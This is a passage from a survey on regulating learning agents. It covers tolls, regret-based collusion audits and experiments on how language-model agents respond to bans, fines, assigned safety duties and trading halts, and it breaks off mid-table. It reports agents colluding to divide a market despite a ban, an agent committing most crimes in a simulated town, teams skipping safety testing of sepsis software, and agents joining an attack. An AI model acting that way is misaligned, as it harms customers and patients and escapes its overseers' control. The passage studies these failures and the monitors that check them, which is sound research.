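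The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules that use only the current state. It doesn't cover potential games or two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, because there an agent's own payoffs reveal enough about the other's. It also doesn't apply to agents that use randomness and memory. Hart and Mas-Colell showed in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that agents who experiment at random and remember the last two periods can reach an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, if one exists. The agents are in effect searching for the equilibrium, so reaching it may take a very long time in a large game.

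The 2003 theorem would not apply if agents shared information about their payoffs. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) proves a different impossibility that holds even when the learning rule uses everyone's payoffs. It describes a two-player game whose equilibria form a closed loop. No continuous, deterministic, memoryless rule can make that loop the only place where play ends up. Such a rule would have to continuously deform the space of all strategies, which has no hole, into a ring, and this is impossible without tearing the space. The states where play "ends up" include any state to which agents could keep returning with the help of arbitrarily small errors.

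A loop of equilibria is a numerical coincidence that almost any small change in payoffs destroys. The result for approximate equilibria is more robust because it holds for a range of similar games, with errors of up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. But Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that much depends on the strict definition. Agents that simply pick one equilibrium and head straight for it reach it in every game and from every starting point.

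But somebody must first compute the equilibrium, and no known method does this efficiently in every game. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every rule guaranteed to converge has a similar problem. They haven't proved this in general, but they did prove that no rule can have both efficiently computable steps and an efficiently computable Lyapunov function in every game, unless two classes of problems that most computer scientists think are different turn out to be the same. So a regulator is unlikely to find one practical stability certificate that works for every game. Song and colleagues' certificate doesn't contradict this, because their alignment assumption excludes the difficult games.

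### What a regulator can add

All these theorems concern agents playing a fixed game without outside intervention, but a regulator can change what the agents know. At a crossing, for example, a traffic light shows green to one driver and red to the other, and each does best to obey if the other does. This is a correlated equilibrium, and Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled learning can reach equilibria of this kind. In their view, coordination must come from either the learning rule or the type of equilibrium. A regulator can supply it through a public signal.

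A regulator can also change the game by changing the payoffs. Suppose that in the three-player example, differing from the next player is worth 1. The regulator assigns A to players 1 and 2 and B to player 3, and reliably imposes a fine of 2 on anyone who disobeys. Obeying is now best whatever the others do, so the assigned outcome is stable and any sensible learning rule leads to it. If everyone obeys, the regulator collects no fines. The players earn 2 in total, compared with an average of 1.5 from tossing coins, but player 1 earns nothing instead of an average of 0.5 because of the assignment the regulator chose.

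### Tolls and Braess's paradox

The idea of a toll equal to the harm done to others goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who made the standard case for intervention in 1920. A driver who joins a busy road considers her own delay but not the delay she causes others, so without a toll too many people use the road.

*Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (2026) gives an example in which drivers learn which of two routes to take. Route A takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it, and the other route takes half an hour however many use it. Without a toll, half the drivers learn to take route A, and everyone spends half an hour on the road. With a fixed toll on route A worth a quarter of an hour, a quarter of the drivers take it, and the average travel time falls from 1/2 to 7/16 of an hour. The result holds for very patient learners. A slightly wrong toll adds at most twice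 the largest toll error to the total travel time.

The whole gain of 1/16 is in the toll revenue, so the drivers are no better off until someone returns that money to them. Those on route A drive for a quarter of an hour and pay a toll equivalent to another quarter, while the rest still drive for half an hour.

The standard warning comes from the mathematician Dietrich Braess, who showed in 1968 that a new road can slow everyone down. Suppose that two routes each consist of a wide road that always takes an hour and a narrow one that takes as many hours as the share of drivers using it. The drivers split evenly and take 1.5 hours. A planner then opens a shortcut that takes no time and lets drivers use both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones. Everyone takes it, so each narrow road now takes an hour and the trip takes two. Nobody gains by switching back, because the old routes now take two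 hours as well.

Braess's paradox is an argument against adding options without working out how people will respond, but it can also justify a restriction. At full traffic, closing the shortcut shortens everyone's trip by half an hour. With only 40% as many drivers, the trip takes 48 minutes with the shortcut and 72 without it, so closing it lengthens every trip by 24 minutes. A regulator setting a permanent rule therefore has to know how much traffic to expect.

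A regulator needs less information to use a toll that responds to traffic. In *Nash Equilibrium Learning In Large Populations With First-Order Payoff Modifications* (2025), half the drivers in a network of this type take the middle route at equilibrium when there is no toll. The paper proposes a toll on that route that rises while drivers use it and slowly falls when they stop. The route empties under three different learning rules, and the regulator doesn't need to know exactly how drivers weigh money against time.

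### A toll that improves the target and ruins the approach

Tolls can also make traffic unstable. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, studied a large population that chooses between two routes every day using multiplicative weights. If a share x takes route 1 today, tomorrow's share is

x / (x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − b))),

where b is the equilibrium share. The number a is roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of drivers and by how steeply delays rise with traffic. When x is above b, route 1 is the slower one, and its share falls.

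Close to the equilibrium, each day multiplies the error by 1 − ab(1 − b), so the error shrinks only if ab(1 − b) is less than 2. The same limit applies to a regulator who corrects errors using up-to-date measurements, except that here the drivers make the corrections.

With a = 9 and b = 0.7, the result is 1.89, so the equilibrium is stable. In the basic version of the game, the drivers' own equilibrium already minimises total delay, so a toll cannot reduce it. But the stability analysis also applies when routes have fixed delays. Suppose there are N drivers, route 1 takes 0.7Nx, and route 2 takes 0.3N(1 − x) plus a fixed 0.4N. Drivers still settle with 70% on route 1, although an even split would minimise the average delay. A toll of 0.2N on route 1, set by Pigou's reasoning, moves b to 0.5.

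| | Share on route 1 | ab(1 − b) | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No toll | 70% | 1.89 | 0.49N |
| Toll, if drivers settled | 50% | 2.25 | 0.45N |
| Toll, with drivers learning | alternates between 22% and 78% | 2.25 | 0.53N |

With the toll, a share of 51% becomes 48.8% the next day, then 51.6%, then 48.0%, and the swings grow until most drivers crowd onto one route one day and the other route the next. The average delay ends up higher than with no toll. The toll is the right size and the drivers learn exactly as before, but with multiplicative weights, a given difference in delay moves the most people when both routes are equally popular. The toll moves the equilibrium to a better split that is close to even, where drivers react too strongly to differences in delay for the traffic to settle.

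A regulator could easily miss this. The share on route 1 averages the intended 50% over any two days, so the toll would appear to be working perfectly in monthly traffic counts. Chotibut and colleagues proved that the long-run average always equals b, even when daily traffic is chaotic. They also proved that chaos eventually sets in as demand grows, unless b is exactly 0.5. At 0.5, the traffic alternates between two states instead, and in the basic game the average delay can approach twice the minimum.

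These drivers do have regret, because their learning rate never falls. A falling rate would restore the no-regret guarantee, but possibly only after a very long period of chaos, which a growing population could prolong indefinitely. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) considers the objection that a designer could choose the right learning rate. An all-knowing designer could do so in a simple symmetric game, but the right rate depends on the number of drivers, and a regulator seldom chooses how other people's agents learn.

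Staggering the decisions would be more practical. If a random half of the drivers reconsidered their route each day, the daily multiplier in the tolled example would go from −1.25 to −0.125, and the swings would die out within days. Better information could also work. If drivers relied on a published congestion figure weighted three quarters to today's traffic and one quarter to yesterday's, small swings would shrink by about a quarter each day. With equal weights, the swings would still grow because the figure would be too out of date.

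*Learning in Large Populations With Anticipatory Payoffs* (2026) proposes a toll on the growth of congestion, with a temporary bonus for routes that are emptying. In its example, where drivers adjust continuously, this makes them switch routes gradually. It would have the opposite effect in the two-route game above, where drivers adjust once a day and already overreact to the latest change, because the toll would make them react even more.

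Tolls can prevent traffic from settling even when nobody is learning. *Nash Flows Over Time with Tolls* (Rosner, Schröder and Vargas Koch, 2025) models queues at bottlenecks, with every driver taking the cheapest path. The equilibrium reaches a steady state without tolls but may not with them.

### Rules fitted to past behaviour

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that data gathered under one policy are a poor guide to the effects of another, because people's behaviour partly reflects the policy they live under. The two-route game is a small example of this argument, known as the Lucas critique. Before the toll, a regulator would have seen small disturbances shrink by 11% a day. That rate held only when drivers were split 70 to 30, but the regulator might have taken it for a fact about drivers in general.

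Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, made the related point in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once an authority starts using it for control. This is now known as Goodhart's law. Kohli's index of agents' total buying and selling, for instance, predicted losses well in a simulation where nobody had reason to manipulate it. If a regulator taxed agents for a high index, learning agents might split their orders across venues that the index didn't cover, which would lower the index without removing the danger.

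The usual reply to the Lucas critique is to base policy on whatever stays the same when the policy changes. For learning agents, low regret is a good candidate, because an agent that keeps its regret low whatever the payoffs will still do so when a regulator's payments are added to them. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) assume only that the agents have low regret. Their regulator pays the agents for particular actions and infers their payoffs from how they respond. The number of rounds this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the game, and the regulator can then steer the agents to an equilibrium of its choice.

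The cost of steering seems to depend on the target behavior. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026), a mediator recommends actions to agents with private information and pays them to obey. Over time, both disobedience and the average payment shrink to zero. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025) describes a game where the mediator has to keep paying at a constant average rate. This is probably because agents need only temporary payments to adopt behavior that suits them once everyone follows it, but need permanent payments to act against their own interests.

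Two other recent results concern a planner who adjusts incentives while the agents adapt:

- Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*, alternate between incentives that test the agents' private costs and incentives that use the current estimates. The estimation error shrinks with the square root of time, so halving it takes four times as long.
- *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (2026) proves convergence to the social optimum if the planner adjusts incentives more slowly than the agents adapt. The proof assumes that the agents would settle if the incentive stayed fixed, which the drivers in the tolled two-route game don't do.

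Both assume that agents respond to current incentives without trying to influence future ones. An agent that understood the planner's method might accept losses now to make its costs look higher and get better terms later. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee probably wouldn't cover such an agent either, since it would be deliberately accepting regret.

### Auditing a pricing algorithm's regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose that regulators also use regret to test pricing algorithms for collusion, working from the algorithms' data without seeing the code. In one of their examples, two sellers with costs of 0.10 and 0.20 would charge about 0.50 and 0.55 in competition, but could earn more together by charging 0.60 and 0.66. At those higher prices, each would gain by undercutting the other. A seller who never does so accumulates regret, which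 the audit is designed to detect.

The seller's algorithm records each price, the resulting sales, and the probability with which it chose that price. Because the algorithm sometimes tries other prices, the auditor can estimate how much the seller would have sold at those prices. If the algorithm chooses a price 10% of the time, the auditor counts each sale at that price ten times to make up for the rounds in which the algorithm chose a different one. The auditor then calculates the seller's swap regret for each plausible level of costs, and the seller passes if the lowest result is small enough.

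The audit uses swap regret because a rival can exploit agents that have only low ordinary regret. Algorithms such as multiplicative weights judge each action by its whole record. In an example in Hartline's review, a rival makes one action look good for the first half of the game and then changes its behaviour, but the learner keeps favouring that action because of its earlier record. The rival earns about 1 per round, although no fixed strategy would earn it more than zero. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) built a market where this kind of manipulation keeps prices above the competitive level for a substantial share of the time. Both sellers profit and have vanishing ordinary regret, so an audit that checked only ordinary regret would pass them.

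Passing the stronger audit means that, for at least one plausible level of costs, the seller could not have earned much more by consistently replacing any of its prices with another. If every seller passes at its true costs, prices cannot stay above the competitive level. Auditing only some sellers is not enough to guarantee this. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that prices can stay above the competitive level, within a constant factor of the monopoly price, when one seller uses any no-regret algorithm and the other optimises against it. The first seller could pass the audit, and only an audit of the second would reveal the problem.

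The audit's biggest weakness is that the auditor may not know a seller's costs. Suppose that, given its rivals' prices, a seller sells 1 − p units at a price of p. If its costs are zero, its best price is 0.50. If each unit cost 0.20, its best price would be 0.60, so an auditor who considers that cost plausible will pass a zero-cost seller that overcharges by setting a price of 0.60. Hartline and colleagues found in simulations that sellers using Q-learning, a common trial-and-error algorithm, had high regret when the auditor knew their costs precisely and low regret when it allowed a wide range of costs. They suggest that regulators investigate what costs are reasonable in each market.

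Even with known costs, the audit may need an enormous amount of data. The seller who charges 0.60 earns 0.24 per round instead of 0.25, so its regret is only 0.01. The original test passes sellers whose regret is below a threshold r and fails those above 2r, so r would have to be below 0.005. The number of rounds that guarantees a reliable result is proportional to

(k × highest price / (α × r))² × log(k/δ),

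where k is the number of price levels, α is the lowest probability with which the seller tries any price, and δ is the chance of error. With ten price levels up to 1, α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 200 billion, before a constant that the theorem leaves open. Fewer rounds may be enough in practice, but Hartline and colleagues accept that the method suits online markets with very frequent sales.

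The audit also covers only one run of the algorithm. A seller who tosses a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one will pass if the competitive one comes up. Hartline and colleagues defend this because data from one run cannot show what the algorithm would have done otherwise. An incompetent seller who isn't colluding with anyone can also fail, which they consider acceptable because good pricing algorithms are easy to obtain.

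The audit also does not test whether prices are steady. Swap regret is an average over many rounds, and the players who cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever have almost none. Two sellers could therefore pass the audit while their prices keep rising and falling.

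## Experiments with bans, fines and assigned duties for groups of AI agents

Game theory's guarantees depend on how agents learn, for example on whether their regret shrinks over time. Language models are not guaranteed to learn in the required way, so researchers have to test by experiment how they respond to a ban or a fine. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran such an experiment in a market with two firms and two products.

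### A written ban and an enforced one

A language model ran each of the two firms. One firm could make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and its rival had the opposite costs. Each could make up to 100 units per round, and a product's price fell as the firms made more of it. The models saw the last 30 rounds of prices, quantities and profits and kept their own notes, but could not exchange messages. Lin and colleagues, who designed this market in 2024, had found that profit-seeking models soon divided it up, with each firm making almost only the product that cost it less to produce.

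Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues paired each of three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with itself and with the others. They ran each of the six pairings 15 times with no rule, 15 times with a written ban and 15 times with enforcement. The ban, which was part of the prompt, prohibited coordinating output, specialising in one product and holding back production to raise prices, and included a warning that someone might be monitoring. Under enforcement, outside software watched the market and imposed penalties.

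| Signs of collusion | No rule | Written ban | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Moderate | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| Strong | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| Severe | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

These grades, from 0 (no signs) to 4 (severe), depend on how far each firm specialises and how far one firm dominates each product, compared with what competing firms would do. The written ban had no consistent effect. The average grade fell from 3.2 to 2.4 when Grok-4 Fast ran both firms, but rose from 2.9 to 3.6 when GPT-5 Mini did. Enforcement lowered the average in all six pairings. If enforcement had no effect, all six averages would move in the same direction only about 3% of the time.

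### The detector, the penalties and the way back

The detector is ordinary software with fixed thresholds, and it reads only public market results. It looks for firms that change their output in the same direction at the same time, firms whose outputs stay unusually similar for several rounds, a product that one firm dominates, and a firm that makes mostly one product. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set the thresholds to give few false alarms, and accepted that the detector would miss some early collusion.

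A firm that triggers the detector gets a warning first, which costs nothing. If the signs persist, it pays a fine of 35% of the round's profits, then 75%, then 100%, with a minimum of $200. The last resort is suspension, which forces the firm's production to zero for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

Warnings and suspensions expire. A fined firm can also earn a credit, which lowers its fine by one step, by improving its behaviour for two consecutive rounds. It qualifies only if the market's concentration index is 0.65 or less. The index is the sum of the firms' squared market shares, so 0.65 corresponds to a split of about 77 to 23 between two firms. The aim is to make returning to competition worthwhile even for a firm that has already paid fines.

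### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose collusion brings a firm an extra gain G, and the regulator detects it with probability p and then imposes a penalty S. On average, colluding changes the firm's profit by G − pS, so it doesn't pay if

pS ≥ G.

If the gain is 100 and the regulator detects one case in four, the penalty must be at least 400.

In Lin and colleagues' version of the market, a product's price is 100 minus half its total output. Two competing firms would each earn about $1,444 a round. If each sold only its cheaper product and charged the monopoly price, each would earn $1,800, about $356 more. A 35% fine takes $630 of that $1,800, so it offsets the gain if the firm pays it in at least 56% of rounds. A 75% fine must be paid in at least 26% of rounds, and a 100% fine in at least 20%. These rates seem achievable because the detector checks every round.

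However, the gain and the penalty must cover the same period. If a firm colludes for five rounds before its first fine, the fine must exceed its gains from all five rounds. In the experiment, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average, and it was normally a warning with no fine. The condition also assumes that the firm can pay and that it cares about its average profit.

### What the fall in collusion leaves open

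The regulating software took enforcement action in 81 of the 90 governed runs. It issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspended firms 12 times. It rejected another 244 requests for suspension because the coordination had not lasted long enough. The published rulebook alone therefore deterred few firms, since firms that expected large enough penalties would have avoided them. At least 34 of the 43 runs that ended with only mild signs of collusion had drawn enforcement, so most of the improvement probably came from firms reacting to warnings and fines. Strong or severe collusion still occurred in 22 runs, about a quarter.

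A more serious problem is that the detector uses concentration and specialisation, the same two measures used to judge whether enforcement succeeded. The experiment therefore shows that firms moved away from what the software penalised, but not that customers were better off. For example, Lin and colleagues often saw firms make about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. This would count as severe collusion, even though their demand curve gives a price of $57.50, lower than the $63.33 that competing firms would charge. Total profits were 16% lower with enforcement than with no rule, but the fines account for part of that fall.

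The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the fines from the effect of the advice. In every round, governed firms received a notice with their current status, their rival's status and instructions for recovery, which included diversifying across products. Firms under the written ban also had instructions not to specialise, but they received no updates on how they were doing. A fourth condition with the same notices but no fines would show how much the fines mattered.

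Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues chose the fines and credits after screening several candidates, then fixed them and collected new runs for the final comparison. This keeps lucky screening runs out of the result, but the rule was still tuned to this market. They acknowledge that their market has no contracts, private information, or firms entering and leaving, and that fixed thresholds can be gamed, as Goodhart's law would suggest. They also call for tests with three or more firms and with firms that can talk to each other.

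Larger markets might need less enforcement. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that adding competing language models broke up collusion. Prices were 22% above the competitive level when the agents were alike, 10% when some were more patient than others, and 7% when they had unequal access to data. But pairing a larger model with a smaller one stabilised collusion, because one led and the other followed. A regulator that relied on diversity would need to know which differences weaken collusion and which stabilise it.

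### Penalties in larger groups

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) adapted the same sequence of warnings, fines and suspensions to a barter market with 18 language-model agents. Each agent produces one good and needs two others. A trading partner can take the goods and deliver nothing. During the 200 rounds, Ng and Shen added programs that always cheat, until these programs made up nearly half the market.

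With no formal rule, honest agents earned an average of 1,209 points each. With warnings, fines and suspensions, they earned 1,288. The best result, 1,556, came from a neutral program that carried out both sides of a trade when both partners chose to use it, so that neither could cheat. Some other arrangements did worse than having no rule. Honest agents earned 852 points under a court that charged a fee for complaints, and 685 under a system in which agents paid to punish each other. They earned 1,130 under binding contracts with a penalty for breach, because agents often rejected the contracts or let them expire, and trade fell from 12,563 exchanges to 2,717.

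Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once and with one model, so the small advantage of the fines could be due to chance. In one run of a separate test of the neutral program, replacing the simple cheats with language models instructed to sabotage the market raised honest agents' earnings by 14%, twice the gap between fines and no rule. The strongest of the six attacks lowered earnings by 13%, but the market kept working.

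Punishment by other agents also failed in an experiment modelled on a study of people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) had agents contribute to a common pot and then let them pay to punish one another. The option to punish slightly lowered contributions. Agents that contributed more tended to attract more punishment, although one of the larger models mostly punished agents that gave little.

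*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of hard limits with sanctions. It put ten agents, all running the same Grok model, in a simulated town where they could work, vote, steal, start fires, and punch or intimidate each other. In eight runs, software blocked all 124 attempted crimes before they took effect. Blocking crime didn't always keep the town going. In one of these runs, seven of the ten agents ran out of energy and died, for reasons unrelated to crime.

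In experiments by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, agents could at first report crimes only at a police station, and few did. Five runs with no enforcement had 191 crimes in total, while five runs under each of two systems of sanctions had 267 and 260. These results give no sign that sanctions reduced crime, but individual runs varied too much to show that sanctions caused it. When agents could report from anywhere, a record of signed actions proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% when proof depended on witnesses. Five runs with the record had 118 crimes, compared with 154 when proof depended on witnesses.

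The deterrence condition helps explain why crime continued. An agent gained 80 points of influence from intimidation and lost 210 if a report against it was proven. Agents reported about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was only about 69 points even if every report was proven. Crime would no longer have brought a net gain if agents had reported at least 38% of cases, or if the penalty had been about 242 points.

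But a larger penalty might not have worked on the main offender. One agent, whose instructions told it to manufacture conflict, committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. In its written reasoning, the main offender treated being reported as more conflict rather than as a setback. An agent that seeks conflict doesn't weigh lost points against the gains from a crime in the way the deterrence condition assumes. Some offenders also attacked the agents that had reported them, which gives victims a reason not to report.

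Whoever runs the software that refuses actions in advance can abuse it. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues let one of three organisations run it and cheat, that organisation's agents committed 71 crimes, and all 55 of its false accusations succeeded. When the other organisations checked each action independently, its agents committed no crimes and none of its false accusations succeeded. Two of the paper's three authors designed the record-keeping protocol that performed well in the experiment, though they registered their hypotheses in advance and published all the runs.

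### Assigning a duty

Fines penalize agents that do something wrong, but groups of agents can also fail because each does its own job and nobody checks the result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. Each had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

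With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for software built by teams than for software built by single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data or to fix the failures they found. In a statistical analysis, these differences in behaviour accounted for 84% of the gap, but Srinivasan and colleagues caution that this isn't a causal estimate.

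The experiments tested many remedies, with about 30 runs for each model and team design. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't reliably help either. Giving one programmer that responsibility, along with the power to change any file, worked better. Averaged over the five models, this safety lead raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points. A written safety specification alone raised it by 15 points, and the two together raised it by 32.

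The safety lead's effect varied widely between models. It raised the share by 79 points for Mythos Preview and had no effect for Opus 4.1. The remedy was also weaker in a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation. There, the lead alone improved the safety score by 1.5 points, which could be chance, and the lead with a specification improved it by 8.5 points. Srinivasan and colleagues measure success by how closely a team matches a single agent's choice, so success doesn't show that the team strikes the right balance between safety and cost.

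### Sharing a resource among different owners

Those teams had one owner and one task. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people who all want the same limited resource. It used 77 scenarios in four settings to compare teams, in which each person has their own agent, with a single coordinator agent that serves everyone.

In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers share a computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. Teams whose agents could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value with Claude Opus 5 and 12% with Sonnet 5, while coordinators achieved 64% and 32%. Many agents in large teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own helped at every team size. When the lead also had instructions to rank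 jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, but teams of sixteen did not.

A lead was much less useful in a setting where personal assistants place a joint food order or book a trip. Teams often ignored one person's explicit request, usually because an agent confirmed the order before reading a message about it. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases with several remedies, using Opus 5 and Sonnet 5:

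| Remedy | Request met, Opus 5 | Request met, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None, simply run again | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead may confirm the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No confirmation until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

Blocking confirmation is a hard limit on the order of steps. Written rules against overriding others or confirming early helped a little, but teams still performed well below the coordinator.

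Written instructions can be enough in other settings. In a simulated clinic, each patient's agent had to find an urgent appointment in a full calendar and rebook whoever lost their place. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 70.5% of cases. With instructions to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call, they succeeded in 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. These instructions probably worked where the written ban in the two-firm market failed because they told agents how to do what their users already wanted, while the ban asked agents to give up profit.

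Giving every agent the same information is not always enough to coordinate them. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between a service that could complete six jobs and one that could complete two. Evidence that the larger service was working again brought agents back to it, but sometimes all nine chose it, so only six jobs got done. If each agent had chosen the larger service at random 81% of the time, they would have completed 7.29 jobs on average. A regulator that told seven agents to use the larger service and two to use the smaller would get eight jobs done, the most the two services can complete.

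Agents can also write their own rules. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions and Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five agents sharing a fishery propose and vote on rules, and software then enforced the rules that passed. When fish were plentiful, this raised the chance that all five survived by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when there were too few fish to feed everyone.

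### Changing the model and keeping the rules

Because the effects of fines and leads vary so much between models, a regulator would want rules that still hold after an agent's owner switches models. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, tested whether rules can hold through such changes in a simulated settlement where agents haul water and mine ore. A central ledger checks every attempted action against the state of the world and records only valid ones. The researchers disabled parts of the agents' decision-making, erased their memories in the middle of a task, fed them false information, and replaced them all with a language model.

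Behaviour changed greatly, but five properties held in every run. For example, there was always one official history, and the ledger never accepted the same piece of work twice. Agents that believed a false report wasted about 900 actions per run, and the ledger rejected all 5,455 of the resulting attempts. The rules protected the record but didn't make the settlement productive. Each condition had only three runs, and none of the agents was looking for a way around the ledger.

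### From the laboratory to larger populations

Experiments like these can show that a rule caused a change, because the researchers vary the rule and keep the agents and their surroundings the same. They can also refute a general claim with one clear counterexample, as they have for the claim that a written ban will always stop language models from dividing a market.

A low failure rate is not a guarantee. Even if all 90 runs were independent, five severe cases are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 12%. At the observed rate, an authority overseeing 1,000 such markets would expect about 56 severe cases.

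Group size can change the result as well as the number of failures. The lead agent outperformed the coordinator in teams of eight but not in teams of sixteen. In May's model, growth alone can make a group unstable, and nobody can find the size at which this happens by testing only smaller groups.

Tests of today's models do not show how more capable ones will respond. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between teams and single agents in the sepsis task and the smallest in the news task, so the gap did not consistently grow or shrink with capability. More capable agents may also find ways around a rule that weaker ones never try. Hyland-Wood and colleagues gave their agents no means of attacking the software that enforced the rules, but they cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents met through a shared software cache and most of those active there joined an attack.

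Hard limits enforced by software depend less on the agents. In the simulated town, eight runs without a crime would be weak evidence on their own. The assurance comes from how the software works, and it covers only the listed actions. In another run, the software capped the number of intimidations, and the agents turned to punching once they reached the cap.

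## Simulated markets in which AI traders meet trading halts

Researchers test trading rules for AI agents in simulated markets because they cannot crash a real stock exchange to see which rule would have prevented the crash. Wang and Saxena's simulation is the most directly relevant to trading halts. They measured how three language models trade, filled an artificial market with hundreds of agents with the same habits as those models, and then added rules one at a time.

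### From measured decisions to a simulated crash

The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model received 108 market descriptions three times. In every description, it held 300 shares and had to buy, sell or hold. The descriptions differed in how the price had moved over the last five minutes, whether the holding was already losing money, and whether there was an unconfirmed report of bad news about the company.

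All three models sold on the bad news (DeepSeek and Gemini every time, Luna in 77% of cases), and when they sold, they nearly always sold everything. They differed more in how they reacted to price changes alone. Luna never traded without a headline. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen 6% and the holding was losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall, but it also sold some losing holdings.

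The simulation covers one hour of trading in a single stock worth $100 a share. "Value traders" buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above, and they trade more as the gap widens. Net selling lowers the price in proportion to the number of shares sold. This effect grows up to fivefold when prices are volatile, because buyers tend to withdraw then. Each AI agent holds 300 shares and makes one decision every four minutes, about as long as a decision takes in TradingAgents, a popular open-source trading program. Each agent buys or sells with the probabilities that Wang and Saxena measured for its model.

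They then applied three shocks: a false headline, a moderate burst of selling by an outsider, and a larger burst that resembles the US crash of May 2010. Without AI agents, the shocks lowered the price by 0.1%, 2.6% and 9.2%, respectively.

With 100 DeepSeek agents, the false headline pushed the price down by 5% or more in 2% of runs. With 200 agents it did so in 92% of runs, and with 300 or more in every run. The agents all sell within one four-minute cycle, faster than the value traders can buy. The outsider in the moderate burst sells more shares, 120,000 compared with the 90,000 that 300 agents hold, but takes ten minutes to sell them. In the 2010-sized crash, 200 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall to 13.8%, and 400 deepened it to 17.3%.

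### Why the exchange's pause did not start

US exchanges limit sudden moves in a single share with a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down, which confines the price to a moving band and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge. In the simulation, the band extends 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes, and 15 seconds at the edge sets off a five-minute pause. Wang and Saxena simulated the false headline 300 times under this rule, with each of the three models at 200 and 400 agents, and no run triggered a pause.

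This happened because the average fell as the agents sold, and the band fell with it. Suppose the price drops steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes. The last five minutes consist of one minute at $100 and four that average $96, so the five-minute average is $96.80 and the lower edge of the band is $91.96. The price has lost 8% without touching the edge, whereas a sudden fall would have hit it at $95. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell by 8.2% under the rule and 9.6% without it. The band probably held the price back for a few seconds, but never for the 15 seconds needed to trigger a pause.

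In the 2010-sized crash, trading did pause, about twice per run. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell by 12.9% with the rule and 17.3% without it. The figures are comparable because both come from 50 runs with the same model, shock, number of agents and random numbers. Without agents, the price fell by 9.2% whether or not the rule applied, probably because, by the arithmetic above, a steady five-minute fall reaches the band only at about 9.5%.

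The agents therefore added 8.1 percentage points to the crash without the rule and 3.7 with it, so the pause removed a little over half of their effect. One likely reason it didn't remove the rest is that the agents' orders stay queued during a pause and go through when it ends. The result also depends on the model. Luna agents add nothing to this crash, and 400 Gemini agents deepen it only to 10.8%.

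### Stopping the agents instead of the market

Wang and Saxena also tested two controls inside the trading system, where ordinary software sits between the language model and the exchange. The first, a freeze, blocks all new orders from the AI agents for ten minutes if the price falls unusually fast within a minute. The threshold is three times the standard deviation of one-minute price changes in a calm market, or a fall of roughly 0.2% here. The software can apply the freeze without waiting four minutes for a model to finish reasoning.

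The second control is a hard loss limit. It stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position, and caps the position at 300 shares. The software uses the broker's prices, so nothing the model reads or writes can change the limit.

The average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents was:

| Rule | False headline | Moderate selling | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
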